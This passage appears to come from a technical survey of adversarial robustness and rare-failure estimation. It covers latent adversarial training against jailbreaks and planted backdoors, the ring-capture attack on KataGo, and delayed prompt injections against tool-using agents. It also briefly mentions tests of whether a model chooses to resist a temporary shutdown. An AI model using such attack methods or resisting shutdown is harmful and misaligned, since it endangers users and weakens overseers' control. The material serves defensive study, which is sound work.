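| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-18, ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | 0 | 85.9% | 49.9% | 28.7% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
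| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | 0.7 | 72.7% | 49.9% | 35.1% | 25.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty barely changes accuracy under the training attack and raises it under every new attack shown. A developer who tested only with the training attack would see no benefit, only a loss of up to 13 points on clean images. The gains against warping are large, but even with the penalty, accuracy in the last column is little better than guessing among ten classes.

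With perceptual training, the penalty improved robustness more and reduced clean accuracy less. At a perceptual limit of 0.5, it raised accuracy under four attacks combined from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. But accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack alone fell by 7.4 points. At a limit of 1, accuracy under the combined attacks rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%, but accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%.

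### Attacking the activations of a language model

Text is harder to train on in this way, because a small step along a gradient doesn't lead from one word to another. Latent adversarial training instead changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the input. These are continuous, so PGD works on them. The threat is still prompts, not tampering with activations. Defenders hope that many different prompts cause a failure through similar activations, so that training against those activations also covers prompts nobody has written yet.

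The method in Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, needs a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. If f is the part of the model below the attacked layer and g the part above it, the attacker looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \leq \varepsilon} L\left(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\right)$$

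which is the change that makes the harmful answer most likely. The developer then trains the model to give the refusal y with that change in place. In practice the attack changes four layers at once, each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the prompt. Training on harmless conversations alongside keeps the model useful.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the result on Llama-3-8B, a small open model, using attacks that had not generated any of its training examples. The third column below combines latent attacks with attacks on the embeddings, the numerical form in which words enter the model:

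| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request rewritten by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| First words of the answer supplied | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Optimized string of tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Optimized string of tokens (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
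| GCG plus many example exchanges | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable to rewritten requests. The latent version corrected that but lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 2.6 points. On an older Llama model, the latent method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model. R2D2 trains on GCG attacks against the input text. But training against embedding attacks alone had already held the success rate of every attack on the older model to 4.3% or less, so training against attacks on deeper layers may account for only a small part of the gain.

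Backdoors give a more direct test of whether the training works on inputs nobody has found. A backdoor is a trigger phrase planted in the training data that makes the model behave harmfully. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove five of them without using the triggers. For one backdoor, replies to triggered prompts scored −12.9 on a scoring model before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and +2.7 after preference training with latent attacks added. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, which used attacks that raise the loss without aiming for a particular answer, had less consistent results. Some settings strengthened the backdoors they were supposed to remove, and the advantage over training on embeddings was only about 1% for a text classifier tested on adversarial examples written by people.

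A recent variant, *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), trains on 66 statements about personality traits and no harmful examples, so every kind of harmful request is held out. People remain a harder test than automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested four defenses, including latent adversarial training, against experienced human testers, who succeeded more often over several turns of conversation than any of six automated attacks.

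### How a superhuman Go program lost to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to look ahead. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

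Self-play looks like a natural form of adversarial training, since the opponent always tries to win and improves along with the program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether it produces robustness. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a separate program, starting from random parameters, to beat it. The attacker learned only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Its opponents became harder as it improved, from early versions of KataGo without search to the latest version with a large amount of search.

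The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. Wang and colleagues added a rule against such passes, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the corrected program.

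The second attacker won in a completely different way. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. These are the attacker's win rates as KataGo searched more:

| Visits per move by KataGo | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
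| No search, passing rule added | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096, passing rule added | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker loses to human amateurs. Its training used about 14% as much compute as KataGo's, and it learned little about Go beyond this one attack.

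A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The attacking program beat two other superhuman Go programs without any adjustment, but only in 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

People had played and studied with KataGo for years, and to Wang and colleagues' knowledge nobody had used this weakness. Self-play finds easy exploits and trains them away, but the only opponent is a copy with the same strengths and weaknesses. A copy that misjudges rings of stones is unlikely to set a trap with one. KataGo's record was accurate evidence of how it performs against strong opponents, but not of how it would perform against this attacker, which was not a strong player.

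### Three defenses for Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the attacker lost all 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then continued training the attacker against such networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

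Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up by testing three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developer's own, which gave later networks more than twice as much training on ring positions. The original attacker won 0% of its games against the defended program. After fine-tuning, it won 92% with a slight variant of the same strategy. The fine-tuning took 8% of the compute used for the defense.

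Tseng and colleagues started another attacker from an early version that didn't yet use rings, and it found a different weakness. It got KataGo to give up two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. The developer added positions from the new attackers to the training data. Another fine-tuned attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, using a longer and larger ring.

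The second defense had nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker in 18% of its games and against itself in the rest. They then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With at least 16 visits, each new network usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Someone who tested only against those attackers would have concluded that the defense was working.

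To check this, they trained a new attacker against the final network. It started from the same early version as before, so it had not trained against the networks in between. It also learned to capture rings, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended network. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training stopped helping.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer. A ring can stretch across much of the board, so local processing was a plausible cause of the weakness. The transformer version reached top human level, but still lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker and 78% to a fine-tuned one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause, and suspect self-play.

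| Defended program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Fine-tuned ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Attacker that wins two free stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attacker, fine-tuned again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
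| After nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Original ring attacker | 512 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | Fine-tuned ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds did help. The original attacker won 97% of games against the undefended network at 4,096 visits, and the new attacker won 4% against the defended one. But the 4% is partly due to the new attacker's weakness. The last attacker of the contest, with 26% of the defended network's compute, won 42% of games against that network even when the network searched 16 times as much. A new attacker isn't always the most dangerous one, so testers also need old attackers that have been trained further.

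It is debatable how far these results apply to other systems. Go should be an easy case for defenses, because the attacker can only make legal moves, the program is far better than any human, and robustness doesn't have to come at the expense of ordinary play. If defenses fail in Go, it is hard to be optimistic about defending a chatbot that accepts any text. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. These programs train against a single copy of themselves, while image classifiers and language models learn from far more varied data.

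The experiments don't rule out the defense, either. Fine-tuning an attack against a defended network took more compute per point of win rate than the original attack, and Wang and colleagues think that much more adversarial training could make exploiting KataGo take an impractical amount of compute. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect against all of them. In their contest, however, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, which limited how many attacks the defender could learn from.

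### Testing with attackers that had no part in the defense

The Go experiments suggest that any defense that learns from attacks should be retested with new attackers. This complements the diagnostic checks for a broken attack, because an attacker can work correctly and still be one the model was trained against.

1. Freeze the whole system, including any detector, its threshold and the amount of search or reasoning the model may use. Changing any of these after seeing an attack starts a new test.
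2. Train at least one new attacker against the frozen system. It shouldn't start from an attacker used in training or have access to intermediate versions of the defense. A different team and a different search method make it more independent.
3. Separately, continue training the strongest old attackers. They represent someone who follows the published attacks and adapts them.
4. As with PGD steps, give each attacker more compute until its success rate levels off. The new Go attacker needed about 500 days of processor time to win 60% of games at 256 visits, so a small trial might have found nothing.
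5. Repeat the test at every setting that customers will use. An operator who runs the nine-round network at 512 visits has a much weaker defense than one who runs it at 4,096.
6. Report the number of attempts with the success rate. By the rule of three, no losses in 50 games still allows a true loss rate of almost 6% against that attacker.
7. Examine the successful attacks. If they are variants of one the model trained on, the training taught it particular examples and missed the general weakness.

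Most of the Go attackers are not fully independent, because they descend from the same original attacker and all use the same training method. This may partly explain why they tend to use rings. Testing with another method would help show whether there are more weaknesses like the free stones.

### Co-evolved defenses against prompt injection

Developers of language models now run similar contests. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, using about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. GPT-Red trained against a varied population of defenders that were learning at the same time, so it couldn't succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single one. In public competition scenarios that it hadn't trained on, it found more working attacks than human testers had.

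OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6 and also uses it to evaluate models. A low success rate for GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 would therefore be like a Go network beating the attacker it last trained against. Wallace and colleagues themselves call robustness "far from solved".

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) report success with the same general idea on small open models. They first experimented with 48 prompt injections from AgentDojo, the benchmark that simulates an assistant with tools. They rewrote each injection to put the harmful step after several reasonable ones, keeping the attacker's goal, the position of the injected text and the target tool the same. The attack success rate rose from 8.3% to 54.2% against one defense and from 6.2% to 20.8% against another.

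Their defense, CoDeL, trains on delayed attacks like these. In each round, a language model proposes injections and a tree search concentrates on those that succeed, especially those the defender is slow to act on. The defender then trains on its failures. It gains 2 points for refusing a planted instruction and loses 8 for obeying it. It also gains or loses points depending on its progress on the user's task, so it can't score well by refusing everything. A full run takes about 14 hours on eight processors.

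With Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 36.4% to 4.2%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 63.2% to 77.9%. Training on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, without the search, left attack success higher, at 9.7%.

Unlike most, Yang and colleagues tested the finished defender on AutoDojo, a suite that adapts its attacks to the defense. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model is given a ranked list of earlier attempts, proposes reasons they failed and writes a new injection. The only feedback it receives is how often each attempt worked. In one of the paper's tests, this raised attack success against PIGuard from zero to 28.0%, although another defense, which restricts the tools an assistant may use, remained effective. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against CoDeL, compared with 18.9% against the best of the other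 defenses in the comparison. On ASPI, a second adaptive suite, the corresponding rates were 12.4% and 17.5%.

These attackers were not used in CoDeL's training and adapted to the finished model, so this is much better evidence than a score on fixed attacks. But both suites build on AgentDojo, the benchmark CoDeL trained on. AutoDojo keeps AgentDojo's simulated services, tools and user tasks and changes only the planted text. A defender that has learned which tool calls belong to those tasks could reject a new injection because the resulting call doesn't fit the task, and might do worse in an environment with unfamiliar tasks.

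The comparison between defenses is less affected, since Yang and colleagues retrained the best competing defense on the same data. The 8.1% figure is harder to generalize to another setting. AutoDojo also supports a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which has shopping, coding and everyday tasks. Training on AgentDojo and reporting results only for AgentDyn's tasks would separate the two effects, much as Fomin did by holding out whole datasets.

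AutoDojo's attacker also uses little compute by design. It makes few attempts and has no training of its own, whereas the Go attackers trained for hundreds of days of processor time. CoDeL's own attack search could provide a harder test. When Yang and colleagues froze a defender early in training and let only the attacks evolve, attack success rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. Researchers could run a similar experiment on the finished defender by freezing it, restarting the search from scratch on tasks from another benchmark, and continuing until the success rate stopped rising.

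## Estimating failures too rare for the test set to show

New attackers can find failures in a defended system, but they don't show how often it will fail in ordinary use. Some operators need to know that rate even when it is tiny. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one accident per 100 million miles.

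Several methods need far fewer tests than this, but each replaces some of the missing data with an assumption, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on how accurate that assumption is.

### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues tested agents, which are programs that act in an environment, in two simulators. In one, the agent steers a car around a randomly shaped track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, the agent controls a humanoid body that starts in a random standing pose, and it fails if the body falls. Each humanoid agent trained for a little under 300,000 episodes, where an episode is one run from start to finish. After training, the median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even a test of 300,000 episodes would have had a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

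A handful of falls is too few to learn which poses are dangerous. But agents fall much more often early in training, and training already records each starting pose and its outcome. Uesato and colleagues trained a small network on these records to predict the probability f(x) that an agent fails from starting condition x. The network also receives the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it can distinguish weak agents from strong ones.

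To search for failures, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until it failed. These are medians for five agents of each kind:

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |
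| Time to first failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with predictor, including its training | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

The time needed falls only 27-fold for driving and 61-fold for the humanoid, because training the predictor takes most of the remaining time. Each episode would cost far more with a real car and a human test driver, so the saving would be closer to the reduction in episodes.

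Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starting poses that had caused falls in training. It took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall. For one agent it found none, because the agent had learned to handle those poses, though it still fell from others.

### Correcting for the choice of hard tests

A tester who picks hard inputs will see too many failures, so the raw failure rate is useless. Importance sampling corrects for this. If inputs occur in use with probability p(x) and the tester draws them with probability q(x) instead, the estimated failure rate is

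$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)}\, c_t$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if test t ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the importance weight. It makes a failure count for less if the tester went looking for inputs of that kind. The estimate is right on average for any q that includes every input on which the agent can fail, but a bad q makes it vary a great deal from one test run to the next. Uesato and colleagues show that it varies least when q is proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$, where f is the true failure probability. In practice they use the predictor's output for f.

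Suppose that 1% of tracks have a sharp bend at the start, and that the agent crashes on one in 100 of these and one in a million of the others. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 0.0001. A tester who runs 1,000 random tracks will probably see no crash. The square-root rule puts about half of the tests on tracks with sharp bends. If the tester runs 500 tracks of each kind and sees five crashes, all on tracks with sharp bends, each crash has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0001.

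Uesato and colleagues' method saved fewer episodes when estimating the failure rate than when finding a failure. To get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, they needed 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000 (14 times fewer) and 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000 (34 times fewer). Estimating a rate requires accounting for every kind of failure, whereas a search can stop at the first failure it finds.

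The estimates also helped in choosing between models. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so those 36 couldn't be ranked against each other. The version chosen using importance sampling was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability didn't rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

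### When strong agents fail differently

The predictor works only if weak and strong agents fail in related ways, though not necessarily equally often. If every predicted probability is ten times too high, q stays the same, because only the relative sizes matter. But the predictor has to give higher probabilities to the inputs where the strong agent is more likely to fail.

Suppose another 1% of tracks end in a narrow chicane. The weak agents rarely got that far, so the predictor treats these tracks as ordinary, but the strong agent crashes on one in 50 of them. The true failure rate is now about 0.0003. The 500 tests on tracks predicted to be ordinary will include about five chicanes, with a 10% chance of at least one crash. Nine times out of ten, the tester sees no such crash and still estimates about 0.0001, a third of the true rate. In the remaining cases, a single crash with a weight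 of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.002, seven times the true rate. The average over many testers is correct, but most of them get an estimate that is too low.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this danger and describe two partial remedies. Their humanoid predictor gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data. A tester can also run random tests alongside and use their result if they turn up several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The random tests would seldom help in the chicane example, where 1,000 of them have only about a one in four chance of producing a crash.

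*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates failure rates without using weaker versions of the model. Its method learns from a small number of runs which inputs a language model tends to get wrong, then uses importance sampling to sample those inputs more often. Among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate, estimated failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

### Rare replies to a single prompt

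A language model can also fail only rarely on a single prompt, because it picks its words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

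To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding to its activations a vector that makes refusals less likely. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters. It also uses another language model to judge which replies are harmful, so errors in those judgments affect the estimate.

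The probability of a harmful reply to one prompt does little to predict the probability for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to make a harmful reply more likely. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A developer therefore needs to know how these probabilities vary over all the queries users might send.

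### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a given bad behavior its elicitation probability. A test can contain no bad replies and still show that some queries come closer to producing one than others. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which lets a developer extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment:

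1. Draw m test queries from the distribution expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$, by least squares.
5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

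$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The line has a basis in extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is nearly straight on this scale.

For example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ for the top 1% and $10^{-4}$ for the top 0.1%. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it will fall by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 at 10,000 and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behavior in about 1.7% of replies, compared with about 0.01% for the worst test query.

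Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the results for up to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because sampling thousands of replies to every query would have taken too much compute. They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether different system prompts (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) would lead the model to choose a misaligned action, such as resisting a temporary shutdown.

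The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The last column is a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores:

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with a harmful keyword probability above a threshold | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in the whole deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
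| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. The errors varied widely, since 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten and some of the others must have been far off. A choice between two options leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude, so the tiny error for misaligned choices doesn't mean that the method works better there. Using 1,000 test queries instead of 100 reduced the average error in the first row from 2.0 to 1.3.

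A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. When forecasting the highest harmful-sentence probability, the line was too low 34% of the time and the bell curve 72%. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled actual replies and counted those containing useful instructions. The line correctly predicted 75% of the cases where no test query succeeded more than half the time but some deployment query did.

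### Rare kinds of query

Forecasts did worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a line fitted to 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the next 2,050, which is less than ten times as many prompts.

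Jones and colleagues explain that the line can fail in two ways. The tail of the scores may curve away from the line as the number of queries grows. Or deployment may include a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will include about 100. The line then describes only the common prompts. They generated all the queries for a given substance from the same instructions, so their data probably had fewer rare kinds than real conversations do.

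No forecasting method can fix this if common queries carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split the prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and penalize the error in forecasting the deployment from the test set. They allow only changes that lower a prompt's risk score, so that the model can't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. This reduced the squared forecast error 14- to 60-fold in two artificial settings. On the toxic prompts, with a gentler version of the training, the median reduction was 3.3-fold. The method can't help with kinds of queries that are also missing from the training prompts.

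### Reaching a rare event in stages

If failures come in degrees, a tester can approach a rare one step by step. Let r measure how bad a reply is, and let $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots < \tau_k$ be a series of rising thresholds. Then

$$P(r \geq \tau_k) = P(r \geq \tau_1)\, P(r \geq \tau_2 \mid r \geq \tau_1) \cdots P(r \geq \tau_k \mid r \geq \tau_{k-1})$$

At each stage, the tester keeps the inputs that passed the last threshold, makes small random changes to them, and discards any changed input that falls below it. If 10% of inputs pass at each of the first three stages and 20% pass at the fourth, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000, although the tester never had to estimate a rate below one in ten at any stage. This method couldn't work in the humanoid experiments because they recorded each episode only as a fall or no fall.

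In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this method to estimate how often language models produce extremely long replies. The method needs only prompts and replies, so it also worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The researchers made prompts they could vary in small steps by turning random numbers into strings of tokens (the word pieces that language models read), using another model's vocabulary. Because users don't write prompts this way, Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment and recommend using them to compare models under identical conditions.

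### Estimates from a model's internals

Importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that an estimate may still be possible. Their example is SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives one particular string is infeasible, but if we treat the output as random, the probability of that string is about $2^{-256}$. Understanding how a language model computes its output might likewise let us estimate how often it fails, even when no search can find a failure.

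Wu and Hilton tried this on very small language models, with one to four layers. They fed the models random strings of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They found the true probabilities, between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, by running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Their main method that uses the model's internals records the activations just before the output for many random inputs. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favors the target token. It then combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other input. With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimated probability of the target token is the share of combinations that would produce it. The calculation assumes that the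 two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Recombining activations did better than random sampling but worse than importance sampling guided by gradients. However, Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without that adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoided the zeros but overestimated the probabilities.

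Parulekar and Liu's own method also uses rising thresholds, but changes the activations instead of the text. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more erratic from token to token, and some of the activations it produces may not correspond to any real text. The better method depends on the purpose, since a developer worried about a catastrophe may prefer one that tends to overestimate the chance of failure. Parulekar and Liu used the same tiny models and random inputs as Wu and Hilton, and don't regard their estimates as a safety certification.

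*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) starts from a known distribution of inputs, instead of sample inputs, and calculates how the statistics of the activations change from layer to layer. So far this applies to simple, untrained networks with random weights.

### Attackers who don't sample

Each of these estimates applies to a particular distribution of inputs, and an attacker who gets feedback doesn't draw from it. In the first track example, the agent crashes about once in 10,000 episodes. An attacker who can choose the track will always pick a sharp bend, where the agent crashes once in 100 episodes. Uesato and colleagues note that the fastest way to cause a failure, on average, is to keep repeating the starting condition most likely to produce one, much as the test set attack repeats a known mistake.

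The forecasts by Jones and colleagues come closer, because they predict the highest elicitation probability among n queries. But those queries are still drawn at random, so the forecast covers someone who runs the same query generator 100,000 times without looking at the replies. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers of this kind. An adaptive attacker keeps whatever works best and builds on it. Phi-4's replies to the reworded question show how quickly this can work. Getting a harmful reply to the original question would take about a million tries on average, but someone who tried each of the 25 rewordings ten times would have an 88% chance of getting one from the most effective rewording alone.

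Searching for failures can mislead someone who wants to know about ordinary use. Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. A developer who expects both ordinary users and attackers needs a forecast of failures in ordinary use as well as tests with adaptive attacks.

In principle, a failure rate could also rule out successful attacks. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a distribution so wide that every possible input has some probability. If the failure rate under it were lower than the probability of the least likely input, no input could cause the failure. But this would require estimating far smaller rates than in their experiments, which stopped at $10^{-9}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, all equally likely, a particular string of just 20 tokens has a probability of about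 $10^{-94}$.

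## What can be guaranteed for inputs outside both sets

Even a very low failure rate leaves failures for an attacker to find. To rule them out, a developer needs a proof that covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. A certificate covers all sufficiently small changes to one particular input. A selective classifier, which may decline to answer, can have a guaranteed limit on its errors for any test inputs, but it has to refuse some of them.

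### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify very large image classifiers. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier g from any classifier f. To label an image, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label.

A small change to the image barely moves this cloud of noisy copies, so it can't change many of the votes. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, $p_A$ the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g's label stays the same under every change whose ℓ2 norm is less than

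$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The proof considers the worst possible f. With two labels and a change δ, this is a linear classifier whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ. The change then lowers the top label's probability from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Ford and colleagues used the same expression to estimate the distance to an ordinary network's nearest error. For g, it is a guaranteed minimum, whatever f is.

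Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. Here is the procedure for a picture of a stop sign with σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

1. Train f on noisy images, because a classifier trained only on clean ones does badly on noise.
2. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label, "stop sign", as the candidate.
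3. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate. Suppose there are 97,900.
4. Compute a lower limit for $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. Here it is about 97.8%. If it isn't above 50%, decline to answer.
5. Assume that all other votes go to one runner-up, so that $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.978)$ is about 2.0, R = 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0.

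For each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning too large a radius. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker could change one pixel value by the full 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each, and g would still output "stop sign".

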